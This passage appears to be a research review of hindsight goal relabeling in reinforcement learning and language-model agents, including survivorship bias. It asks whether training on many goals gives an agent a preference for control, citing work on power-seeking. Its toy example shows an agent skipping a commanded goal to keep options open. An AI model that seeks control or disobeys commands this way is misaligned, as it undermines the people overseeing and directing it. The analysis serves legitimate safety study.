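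The gain seems to come from the relabeling. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring attempts without changing the instruction, and giving random rewards all helped only slightly. In another simulated task, closing a microwave, the robot's success rate reached 94 percent but fell to 0 when the researchers shuffled the inferred instructions among groups of attempts.

In the microwave task, the robot's early failures often involved a mug, and relabeling rewarded some of them under instructions such as putting the mug in the microwave. By the end of training, the robot no longer went for the mug at all when told to close the door, so practice on the mug goals evidently didn't create a habit that persisted regardless of the command. This is some evidence that goal-reaching is a skill used on command, but a habit of reaching for mugs is much narrower than a preference for control.

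Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, relabel whole routes for an agent that follows written directions through buildings. When the agent strays from the route, a vision-language model writes new directions for the path it actually took, using one human-written example as a guide to style. The agent then learns to imitate its own actions under the new directions. Training gives less weight to examples whose directions match the camera images poorly. The method performed competitively with other approaches while using far fewer expert demonstrations.

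### Relabeling for language-model agents

Language models that carry out long tasks on websites or in software also fail often, and developers commonly throw the failed runs away. Since late 2025, several groups have tried relabeling those runs instead. Most of their methods train the model directly on the relabeled runs or keep written notes from them, without learning a universal value function, so evidence about learned value functions doesn't automatically apply to these methods.

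Relabeling is easiest when a program can check what the model achieved. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) covers arithmetic problems with a target number. If the target is 24 and the model's steps lead to 21, the program changes the target in the prompt to 21 and keeps the run as a success.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, use instructions with several requirements, such as a length, a format and certain keywords. Code checks some of these, and a second language model judges the rest. If an answer meets three requirements out of five, the program deletes the other two from the instruction and gives the answer full reward. It also keeps the original instruction with a reward of 0, so the model can learn which requirements changed the reward. The program favors varied answers for relabeling early in training and answers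 that meet most of the requirements later.

Longer runs need more interpretation to relabel. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit, which fails the task but is still a sound comparison. One language model writes a request that the run does satisfy, and the label is accepted only if a second model from a different developer confirms that it fits. Human reviewers judged 97.1 percent of the accepted labels on web tasks to be valid. Across four models and two benchmarks, adding the relabeled runs raised success by 7.6 to 11.4 points over training on successful runs alone. Some of this gain may not depend on accurate labels, because in one test attaching random requests to failed runs also beat training on successes alone, though by much less.

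Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, also infer an instruction from what a run accomplished, then work out which actions mattered. They first delete the agent's written reasoning, because it reflects the original goal and may describe successes that never happened. Each action's credit is the increase in the log probability that a language model assigns to the inferred instruction when the action and its result are added to the model's input. If the probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the credit is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. A failed database request that leaves the probability unchanged gets a credit of 0, so the agent learns nothing from it.

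The table compares versions of Qwen, a family of open models, in these last three projects. The models in the middle column trained without relabeling. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for each requirement met, Ding used only successful runs, and Lyu and colleagues used only runs that a judge model had approved.

| Test | Before training | Without relabeling | With relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
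| Following instructions (Zhang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.0% |
| Tasks on websites (Ding) | 8.2% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Tasks in GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL (Lyu and colleagues) | 9.5% | 12.3% | 18.2% |

Relabeling can also score actions without creating new training tasks. *RELACE* (2026) puts the agent's last observation into the prompt as its goal. The probability the model then gives each of its past actions helps determine how much credit that action gets.

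Other methods store what the agent has learned as text. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that builds a knowledge base from successful and failed runs. Relabeling failures as successes at other tasks raised the share of successful runs from half to about two thirds, and the agent then did better on every benchmark.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. In one run, an agent in a small grid world failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. It wrote a plan for picking up the star and stored it for later. On such tasks, the agent's average reward was 80 percent higher than that of a standard agent without this memory. On a test of gathering information from simulated colleagues, the method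 also beat the standard agent but was slightly less accurate than the best alternative.

The agent never picked up the star, so the star was not an achieved goal in the 2017 sense, and the plan wasn't guaranteed to work. When the researchers had the agent follow 40 of these plans, it reached the goal in 34. Two of the six failures happened because the plan included impossible steps, and the other four because the agent didn't follow its instructions.

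## What relabeled values measure, and how luck distorts them

Relabeling counts whatever state the agent reached as a success, whether it got there through its own choices or by luck. Values learned from these records may not distinguish the two.

Suppose an agent has two ways to reach a state g. The gamble gets there in one step half the time and otherwise traps the agent in a pit permanently. The safe route takes three steps and always works. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the safe route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the agent should take the safe route. Two common ways of learning from achieved goals can get this wrong, for different reasons.

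### Learning to recognize real futures

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned relabeling into a standalone learning method that uses no reward or bootstrapping. Each training example pairs a state and an action with a second state. In a positive example, the agent reached the second state later in the same attempt, while in a negative example, the second state comes from a randomly chosen record. A network called the *critic* learns to tell positives from negatives.

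Let p(f | s, a) be the chance that f is the later state in a positive example that starts with action a in state s, and let p(f) be the chance that f is the other state in a negative example. If positives and negatives are equally common, the odds that a given pair is real are p(f | s, a) to p(f). A fully trained critic outputs the logarithm of these odds:

critic(s, a, f) = log p(f | s, a) − log p(f)

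A score of 0 means that f follows this action as often as it occurs overall. If f follows the action 20 percent of the time but makes up 5 percent of states overall, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

To reach a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest score for that goal. The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent takes. It does affect comparisons between goals, because a rare state scores higher than a common one that is equally likely to follow.

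The method worked well in simulation. It was the only method compared that learned to move an object from one bin to another. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) still uses a critic of this form, and Bastankhah and colleagues also used one in their work on exploration.

These probabilities describe what the agent did in the past, averaged over all the goals it had at the time, rather than what it would do if it were trying to reach f. In the gamble example, this can reverse the ranking. With a discount of 0.9, the program looks one step ahead 10 percent of the time, two steps ahead 9 percent of the time, and three or more steps ahead the remaining 81 percent. If every recorded trip along the safe route went on to g and stayed there, p(g | s, a) is 0.81 for the safe route and 0.5 for the gamble, which is the right order. But if half of those trips turned off toward other goals, the figure for the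 safe route drops to about 0.41 and the agent gambles, even though the safe route would still reach g every time if the agent followed it to the end.

Collecting new records with the improved policy can reduce this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a round of training makes the policy better, or at least not much worse. Their proof requires the program to discard records in which the agent would have behaved very differently if it had been commanded to reach the goal it achieved. Discarding these records sometimes hurt performance in practice, so they left this step out of their main experiments.

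Methods that measure past behavior may still be a reasonable compromise. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) points out that they often beat Q-learning, whose bootstrapping errors build up over long routes.

The contrastive critic does handle luck properly. Each failed gamble supplies positive examples for the pit, which keeps the gamble's figure for g down to 0.5. This fits results from *OGBench* (2024), which tests agents that learn from fixed recordings. Contrastive learning coped fairly well with mazes that contain random teleporters, while methods that learn only the values of states, without taking actions as input, struggled more. Such methods can't distinguish a better choice from a luckier outcome of the same choice. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same optimism in its own method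 and suggests that separating out the parts of the state that the agent controls could fix it.

### Why relabeling overrates the gamble

Q-learning with hindsight relabeling produces a different error. Suppose the agent takes the gamble 100 times with g as the commanded goal, and the program adds four copies of each record, relabeled with goals from later in the same episode.

| Outcome | Original records, goal g | Relabeled copies, goal g | Relabeled copies, goal "pit" |
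|---|---|---|---|
| Reached g (50 times) | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| Fell into the pit (50 times) | 50 | 0 | 200 |

The buffer now holds 300 records of the gamble with g as the goal, and 250 of them are successes. The estimate for the gamble settles at 0.9 × 250 ÷ 300 = 0.75. The safe route's estimate stays at 0.729 because that route always works, so the agent chooses the gamble. It falls into the pit half the time, although the safe route would have reached g every time. More practice doesn't help, because new gambles add records in the same proportions.

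The estimate rises from 0.72 with three copies per record to 0.81 with eight. With three copies, the agent still chooses the safe route, but only by a narrow margin.

Failures to reach g appear only in the original records. If the agent had taken all its gambles while pursuing other goals, every record with g as the goal would be a success, and the estimate would be 0.9. Training on many goals therefore tends to worsen the distortion, because each goal is commanded less often.

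Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derived the general rule. The program picks the new goal after it knows the outcome, so the goal in a record carries information about what happened. Bayes' rule gives the share of records with goal g in which the next state is s′:

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) ÷ P(g | s, a)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the true chance of the outcome, P(g | s′) is the chance that a record with this outcome has g as its goal, and P(g | s, a) is the average of that second chance over all outcomes. In the gamble, all five records of a success have g as the goal, but only one in five records of a fall does, so the average is 0.6. Successes make up 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.6, or 83 percent, of the records for g, although the true chance of success is 50 percent. Schramm and colleagues call this *survivorship bias*.

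The problem is worse for methods that copy actions from relabeled records without using a value function. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that these methods ignore the actions' failure to reach the original goal, and proposes using that failure as negative feedback.

### Agents that run red lights

Researchers often call the distortion *hindsight bias*, after the human tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened. *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) uses the term for a different concern, that relabeled records contain actions the policy would probably not have taken for the new goal. The paper's remedy was to give relabeled records larger rewards, which sped up learning on two simulated arm tasks. Larger rewards would not stop the agent from gambling, because doubling the reward for relabeled successes multiplies the estimates for the gamble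 and the safe route by the same factor, 1.8.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that chance outcomes distort relabeled values. Their proof adds an action to any world with a finite number of states. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Q-learning with relabeling overrates this action for every goal, from every state where the agent can still move. In their simulation, the agent learned to take the action every time.

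Schramm and colleagues found the same behavior in less artificial settings. In a small grid, the agent took a short path past a square that had a 75 percent chance of disabling it, even though a longer path was safe. In simulations, a car ran red lights, and a wheeled robot repeatedly drove into an obstacle when its usual shortcut was blocked.

### Corrections

Schramm and colleagues correct the values by giving each record a weight that cancels the distortion. In the gamble, each success with g as the goal would count 0.6 times and each fall 3 times. The 250 successes and 50 falls then both add up to 150, and the estimate returns to 0.45. The program has to estimate the weights, using a second output of the network that learns the values. Weights can't recover failures that are missing from the records, so the method also trains on some goals drawn at random, whatever the outcome. The method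 needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as ordinary relabeling. On robot-arm tasks without randomness, the two did equally well.

Blier and Ollivier instead dropped relabeling. For every state the agent visits, their method adds the reward for that state's own goal directly, then spreads value to other states using goals drawn independently of the outcome. This removes the bias, and their agent learned to handle the freeze action. But the updates are noisy, and the agent failed to learn to push a box, which agents trained with ordinary relabeling can do.

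*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes some way toward relabeling only what the agent brought about. It relabels an attempt only if the attempt passes a test for interactions involving the object that the goal is about. This could screen out outcomes that would have happened anyway, but it wouldn't screen out lucky gambles, in which the outcome did depend on the agent's action.

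Luck causes similar trouble when a method builds long routes out of short ones. If the trip from s to w has value 0.81 and the trip from w to g has value 0.9, the whole trip has value at least 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. Joining trips takes far fewer updates than bootstrapping one step at a time. But the shortest pieces are single recorded steps, and the method assumes the agent can repeat each one at will. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimates then converge to the value of the luckiest possible route, however much data there is. The gamble's estimated value would be 0.9, twice its true value.

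In the paper's example, an action leads to a spot one step from the goal half the time and ten steps from it the other half. With a discount of 0.99, the true value is 0.938, but the method gives 0.980, as if the goal were always two steps away, counting the action itself.

They correct this by also training on goals from the whole dataset, with one-step updates that average over the recorded outcomes. They also weight each relabeled record by the average value of the action divided by the value of what actually happened. For a successful gamble, that is 0.45 ÷ (0.9 × 1), so the success gets half weight. The critic supplies both values, so computing the weight takes little compute, but any error in the critic also affects the weight.

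Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the agent plans. Their program places landmarks where recorded paths tend to split, then plans a route from one landmark to the next. Planners usually set a link's length to the estimated distance between its two landmarks, which makes a teleporter look like an excellent shortcut. The new length depends on everywhere that recorded paths went after the second landmark. If some of them ended in a dead end, the link becomes very long or disappears.

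The table compares success rates with and without these corrections.

| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball, with wind half the time (Schramm and colleagues) | 55% | 75% |
| Simulated wheeled robot with a blocked path (Schramm and colleagues) | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| Physical wheeled robot (Schramm and colleagues) | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Teleporter mazes, average of four tests (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 32.5% | 42.2% |
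| Teleporter mazes, average of two tests (Bae and colleagues) | 44.3% | 91.2% |

The comparison in the last row is the best controlled, because only the cost of the links changed. Chowdhury and colleagues changed several things at once, though turning off only the weighting also lowered success in the random mazes. The difference on the physical robot is only two goals out of ten.

Bae and colleagues also varied the number of teleporters. With recordings too short to show a whole route, an older method called HIQL never reached the goal in a maze without teleporters. When teleporters were added, it succeeded about a third of the time, because they sometimes sent it to the right place. A success rate can therefore rise without the agent gaining any control. The new planner still succeeded about 90 percent of the time with four teleporters.

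That planner can be too cautious for an agent whose objective also rewards speed. If the safe route took 20 steps, its value would be only about 0.12, and the gamble would be the better choice despite the pit.

### When nothing is random

Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabeling is unbiased if every action has only one possible outcome in each state and every goal is reachable from every starting state. In the Bayes formula, the single outcome has probability 1 with or without the goal, so choosing the goal afterwards doesn't change that probability. Many simulated robot tasks are like this, which helps explain why relabeling has worked so well on them. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used such tasks to study other errors separately.

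Some of those errors remain. Learned estimates are never exact, and an agent that always picks the highest one tends to pick an overestimate. The contrastive critic still averages over past goals. If half the trips along the safe route turned off toward other places, p(g | s, a) is about 0.41 whether or not the environment is random.

A world can also look random to an agent that doesn't see all of it. In the throwing task, the wind was fixed before each attempt, but the robot couldn't tell whether it was blowing. Schramm and colleagues' correction assumes that nothing relevant is hidden. The correction still helped here, although it made the robot's estimates too low.

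### A hall and a launch pad

Whether a value reflects luck or control matters most when an agent or a researcher adds up values over many goals to judge how good a state is for reaching them. For example, from a hall, the agent can walk to any of ten rooms in two steps. A launch pad throws the agent to one of 100 places at random and leaves it stuck there, like Blier and Ollivier's freeze action. The true values add up to 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 for the hall and 100 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9 for the pad.

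Now suppose the agent has used the pad 10,000 times, with each of the 100 places as the commanded goal 100 times, and the program has made four relabeled copies of each record. For each place, the buffer holds 100 original records, about one of them a success, and about 400 relabeled successes. The estimate for each place is 0.9 × 401 ÷ 500, or about 0.72, and the total for the pad is about 72. An agent that favored states with a high total would leave the hall for the pad, where it has no control over what happens next.

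Contrastive critics don't inflate the pad's value in this way, but they don't single out the hall either. The probabilities of all later states add up to 1 whether the agent starts in a hall or a closet. Averaging the critic's scores doesn't solve this. If the average weights each goal by its share of the records, it can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 when the states that follow are exactly as varied as the records overall. That can happen as easily for a launch pad as for a well-connected hall.

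A preference built on either kind of value could therefore favor states from which many outcomes can follow by luck, as well as states from which the agent can bring about many outcomes.

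## The view that goal-reaching is a skill used on command

A preference for control requires something in the agent that sums values over many goals and acts on the total. On the skill view, goal-reaching training doesn't create anything like that.

### The goal is an input

Take a small map with a hub, H. One step from H leads to A, B or C. One step from A or B leads back to H, and C has no exit. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the correct values are:

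| Agent is at | Goal H | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is at H and the commanded goal is C. Entering C is worth 0.9 × V(C, C) = 0.9. Visiting A first would keep every place within reach a little longer, but is worth only 0.9 × V(A, C) = 0.729. So the agent enters C and can never reach anything else afterward.

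Only the last column of the table affects this choice. The agent may have learned the three zeros in the bottom row perfectly, but they concern goals it doesn't have. C has by far the lowest average goal value (the average of its row), but the rule for choosing actions doesn't use this average. Schaul and colleagues define a separate best policy for each goal. At H, the commanded goal largely determines where the agent ends up, so the agent's effective empowerment is high, but it gives this up as soon as a command requires it.

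The same agent stays out of C when its goal is A or B, because it cannot reach either from there. Someone who saw only those episodes might wrongly conclude that it likes to keep its options open. Commanding the agent to enter C tests for such a preference, because an agent that preferred control strongly enough would refuse or delay.

This argument assumes that the value estimates are correct. A trained network uses the same weights for every goal, so learning about one goal can affect its estimates for another. In the corridor, the network with one number per square sent the agent toward the middle whatever its goal was.

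### Values as knowledge

Sutton and colleagues proposed storing knowledge in value functions. In their account, a value function defines a question about how much reward would follow if the agent acted in a certain way, and the learned estimate is the answer. The answer is accurate if it matches the actual reward. "The approximate value function is the knowledge," they write. Schaul and colleagues similarly call each value function "a chunk of knowledge about the environment".

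The entry V(H, C) = 0.9 fits this description. It is correct if C is one step from H, whether or not anyone wants to go there. Locking the door between them makes the entry incorrect, but it can only frustrate a preference for reaching C.

Horde's demons could also use each other's outputs. One might learn the concept "near an obstacle", defined as the chance of a bump within a few seconds of random movement. Another could use that estimate to predict whether following a wall to its end will leave the robot near an obstacle. A high value from the first demon is then only an input to the second demon's prediction.

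But Sutton and colleagues also point out that people often estimate a policy's values solely to improve the policy. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its estimates determine what it does, even though they are also knowledge. Calling them knowledge explains what they mean but doesn't settle how they influence the agent.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some kinds of goal-reaching require a world model, which is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They showed how to recover this model from a sufficiently capable agent by giving it goals and watching only its choices.

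Suppose a door sometimes opens when an agent pushes it, and the agent will push it 100 times. The agent can reach its goal by going left first if the door then opens at most k times, or by going right first if the door opens more than k times. If the door opens 80 percent of the time, a competent agent goes right when k is 60 and left when k is 90. It switches when k is around 80, so its choices reveal the probability that the door opens.

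The theorem covers agents that can handle goals with up to n subgoals in sequence, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of an outcome is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√(2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.1, the estimate for the door is within 0.19 of the true value when n is 11 and within 0.06 when n is 101. Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average error.

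This partly supports the skill view, because the theorem describes what a versatile agent must know without assuming that it wants anything beyond its current goal. But Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists, "not its specific use". They also note that an accurate model can help with any well-defined objective, which would include gaining control.

The theorem also applies less directly to hindsight-trained agents than it may seem. "Eventually reach state g" is a goal with a single subgoal, and the theorem gives no useful bound for agents that can handle only such goals. It also requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it does not cover the map with the dead end. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state,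 but keeps this requirement.

### Mastery without a drive for mastery

Veeriah and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that an agent can learn to reach everything in its world without an added motive. In their two-room world, some squares made the agent's movements random, and an open door had a 1 percent chance of closing at every step. The agent acted entirely at random at first, and the researchers reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million steps.

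For most of training, the version that favored goals with shrinking errors was ahead of the one that picked goals at random, but both reached complete mastery at about the same point. The agent got no reward for the number of pictures it could reach or for staying near the door switches.

The poor results of the comparison agent, which learned only about its current goal, are hard to interpret. Veeriah and colleagues say the two agents had the same number of updates, but their appendix lists 512 updates per step for the many-goals agent and a batch of 16 for the comparison agent.

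The trained agent reached every goal, which limits how strong any preference for control could have been. Each goal picture shows the door either open or shut. An agent that insisted on keeping the door open, so that both rooms stayed accessible, would have failed to reach many of the goals that show it shut.

A weaker preference could still have gone unnoticed. The agent had 200 steps to reach each goal in a world pictured at only 10 by 10 pixels, so it could have made long detours past the switches and still succeeded. The researchers measured success rather than routes, and they always gave the agent a goal. The study shows that mastery doesn't need an added drive, but it wasn't designed to test whether a drive develops anyway.

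### When the goal is missing

No column of the table corresponds to a blank goal input, so the argument from optimal policies yields no prediction for that case. Several groups have tested trained networks without giving them a goal.

*NoMaD* (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023) trained a navigation policy on more than 100 hours of recorded robot journeys. The goal was a photograph of the destination, which the program hid from the policy in half of the training examples. Without a goal, the policy proposed both left and right turns at a junction and avoided collisions. When given a goal, it proposed only one direction. The system found its target in 98 percent of trials in unfamiliar places and 90 percent in places it had already mapped.

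The policy had learned to imitate recordings in which robots went both ways, so the spread of its proposals need not reflect a wish to keep options open. A separate planner, not the policy, steered the robot toward unexplored areas.

*STEVE-1*, by Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), is closer to hindsight relabeling. They took a model trained on 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos and trained it further on stretches of play, using a short clip from the end of each stretch as the goal. During this training, they left out the goal 10 percent of the time. Even with a goal, the agent often "simply acts according to its prior behavior", which included running around and exploring.

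The researchers countered this with a formula that exaggerates the difference the goal makes:

score = (1 + λ) × (score with the goal) − λ × (score without it)

Suppose the goal is to collect dirt. Digging scores 1.5 with the goal and 0.5 without it, while running scores 2 either way, so the agent usually runs. With λ = 1, digging gets 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 and running gets 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to dig than run. At its best settings, the formula increased the dirt collected 7.5 times and the wood 15 times.

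So a goal-conditioned policy can have a default behavior strong enough to compete with its commands, which counts against the simplest version of the skill view. But this agent's default came largely from its earlier training on how people play Minecraft, so it isn't evidence that practice at reaching goals creates a preference for well-connected places.

Some robot policies barely use the goal they are given. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that succeeded 44.6 percent of the time after training without instructions, compared with 47.8 percent for a version trained with them. The test scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the picture was usually enough to identify the task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that blanking the instruction barely affected another model's performance on one group of object-handling tasks, but made it much worse on long tasks.

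The instruction matters more when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a blank instruction cut the success rate of a model called π0.5 from 91.0 to 31.6 percent on one group of tasks and from 92.6 to 5.8 percent on another. A smaller model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 attempts without an instruction. In a small test, researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

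Making the goal an input therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Veeriah and colleagues' agent couldn't have taken this shortcut, because the same two rooms came with thousands of different goals.

All these policies learned mainly by imitating recorded actions, and their default behavior reflects the recordings. An agent that learns values from reward might behave differently, for example if the program hides the goal during some of its training but still rewards the agent for reaching it. On the map, with A, B and C equally likely, an agent that remembers where it has been should try A, then B, then C. It would reach them after one, three and five steps, for an average value of (0.9 + 0.729 + 0.590) ÷ 3, or about 0.74. Entering C first has an average value of only 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3. Such an agent would learn to leave dead ends until last when the goal is hidden, and might do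 the same whenever its goal input is blank. Its caution would still be instrumental, because it would be searching for a goal it can't see.

### Unfamiliar and impossible goals

Agents often fail at goals they have never practiced. Veeriah and colleagues' agent failed to reach about 40 percent of the goal pictures held back from training, but success rates don't show where it went instead.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), a study of prediction, reports that a network's outputs tend to drift toward a constant as its inputs become less familiar. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. If every action got the same constant, the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. But a network might recognize the state but not the goal. Its score for each action could then drift toward that action's average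 over all the training goals, and on the map the agent would stay out of C.

That would give the agent something like a preference for control whenever its goal was strange enough. This is a conjecture, since the finding is about prediction in general rather than goals. Networks also don't always behave this way. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that networks with unlimited outputs and no normalization layers, which keep internal signals within bounds, tend to continue the last trend they learned, so their estimates become more extreme. An agent could then choose whichever action the trend happened to favor.

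An impossible goal has a correct value of 0 under every policy, as *SUN* (2026) proves for its method of choosing goals. Every action is then equally good, so an optimal agent could take any of them.

Trained agents may not detect that a goal is impossible. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot model that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and still grasped at the bottle's usual position after researchers removed it. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that naming an absent object affected two robot models comparatively little, while blank instructions and changed directions affected them strongly.

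Hindsight relabeling can contribute to this problem, because relabeled goals are always ones the agent reached. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in a small game where an agent must collect a sword and a shield before facing a monster. The agent can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, it can't return to a state without one. One agent in the study planned by generating intermediate targets. About 3 percent of its targets were states that can't exist in the game, and about 5 percent were real states that it could no longer reach. It sometimes judged these targets reachable and built its plans around them.

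The researchers added a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach each target. Half of its training pairs came from within a single attempt. The rest used states from other attempts or targets the agent had made up, so the training also included targets the agent couldn't reach. The agent then made fewer impossible plans and did better on new versions of the game.

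The map could have the same blind spot. If an attempt ends in C, relabeling with later states never produces a record that starts in C and has A as its goal. Only original records, in which the agent got stuck in C while trying to reach somewhere else, can teach the network that V(C, A) is 0. If those are rare, the network may overestimate V(C, A) because A is easy to reach from H and B. The agent then wouldn't recognize C as a dead end, so even a preference for control might not keep it out of C.

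None of these experiments settles whether training on many goals gives an agent a preference for control. The robot and Minecraft policies learned mostly by imitation, and Zhao and colleagues measured whether agents recognized impossible targets, not whether they favored well-connected places. A more direct test would train an agent with relabeling on a map with dead ends, then give it an impossible goal. If all its estimates were tied and it chose at random, it would enter C on a third of its visits to H and have about a 70 percent chance of being stuck there by the third visit. Random choice would not explain an agent that stayed out of C for hundreds of visits, but a preference for control could, as could a mistaken belief that it could still reach the goal from H.

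## The view that many goals favour a preference for control

An agent at H on the map enters C when told to, because only the column for goal C affects its choice. But an agent doesn't always know its next goal. If that goal could be any of the four places, the agent should wait somewhere with good values across the whole row. The opposing view is based on situations like this, where keeping options open is sensible, and holds that training can turn this precaution into a lasting preference.

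### Averaging over goals

Suppose the four goals are equally likely. The average goal values are then:

- H: (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.925
- A and B: (0.9 + 1 + 0.81 + 0.81) ÷ 4 = 0.88
- C: (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar average to define power. The intuition is that people have power if they could achieve many different goals, whichever ones they turn out to have. The formal version, written POWER, averages the best an agent could do over many possible reward functions. In the form that Thorstad (2024) gives in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, it is:

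POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives every state a reward, and V*(s, R) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from s onward. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, because power concerns the future. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as the discount γ approaches 1.

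Averaging a universal value function over goals gives the same kind of quantity. Take one reward function for each goal on the map, paying 1 for every step the agent spends at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let the agent stay put if it likes. From H, with A as the goal, the agent can collect 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. The factor in front is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, so this goal contributes 1. From A, with B as the goal, the rewards start one step later and add up to 8.1, so the contribution is 0.9. Averaging over all four goals gives:

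| Place | Average goal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.925 | 1 |
| A or B | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two measures differ only because POWER doesn't discount the first step. POWER also covers reward functions that aren't goals in this sense. If each place gets a random reward between 0 and 1, a very patient agent will settle in the best place it can reach. The best of n random rewards averages n ÷ (n + 1), so POWER is about 0.8 at H, A and B, from which the agent can reach four places, and 0.5 at C, from which it can reach only one.

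These figures hold only if the values are correct. Averaging the values an agent has learned can give a very different result. For the launch pad, the relabeled values added up to about 80 times the true total.

H's average is only 0.045 higher than A's but 0.675 higher than C's. With a discount of 0.99, the first gap shrinks to 0.005 and the second grows to about 0.74. A patient agent with uncertain goals therefore has a strong reason to avoid traps but hardly any reason to prefer a hub to a room next door.

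Even the reason to avoid traps depends on the mix of goals. If more than about nine goals in ten were C, and the rest were evenly divided, C would be the best place to wait.

### When the average changes the choice

Suppose the agent is at H and will learn its goal after one more step. It stays at H because its expected value when it learns the goal is 0.925 there, compared with 0.88 if it moves to A and 0.25 if it moves to C. Turner studies a similar problem as a game between a person and an AI that learns its objective only later. The AI solves it by maximizing its expected performance over the plausible objectives.

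Now suppose the agent at H has to reach "A or C". Either place is one step away and worth 0.9, so if nothing follows, the agent has no reason to prefer one. But if the program then gives it a second goal, chosen at random from the four, the totals are:

- Go to A: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 1.69
- Go to C: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.13

The agent goes to A. Each recorded change of goal contains just one new goal, but the agent's estimate settles at the average after many updates, so nobody has to program the average into its training.

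If enough goals will come later, the agent will even disobey its current one. Suppose it is at H, its goal is C, and it can skip any goal by staying where it is, after which the program moves on to the next. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no discount between goals.

With one more goal to come, entering C is worth 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 and skipping is worth 0.925, so the agent enters. With two more to come, entering is worth 0.9 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.4. If the agent skips, the value of the two remaining goals depends on which comes next:

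| Next goal | Value of that goal plus the last one |
|---|---|
| H | 1 + 0.925 = 1.925 |
| A or B | 0.9 + 0.88 = 1.78 |
| C | 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 |

The average is about 1.66, so the agent stays at H and ignores the command.

This fits the definition of a preference for control, because the agent gives up its current goal to keep other goals reachable. But the agent values control only as a means, and would enter C if C were the last goal.

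For training to produce this behavior, the goal has to change during a run, and the agent's values have to include rewards from before and after the change. The methods described so far mostly don't meet these conditions. In Hindsight Experience Replay, the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. Schaul and colleagues' values include nothing after arrival, so V(H, C) stays at 0.9 however many goals come later. Training on thousands of goals, one per episode, gives the agent no incentive to prefer control.

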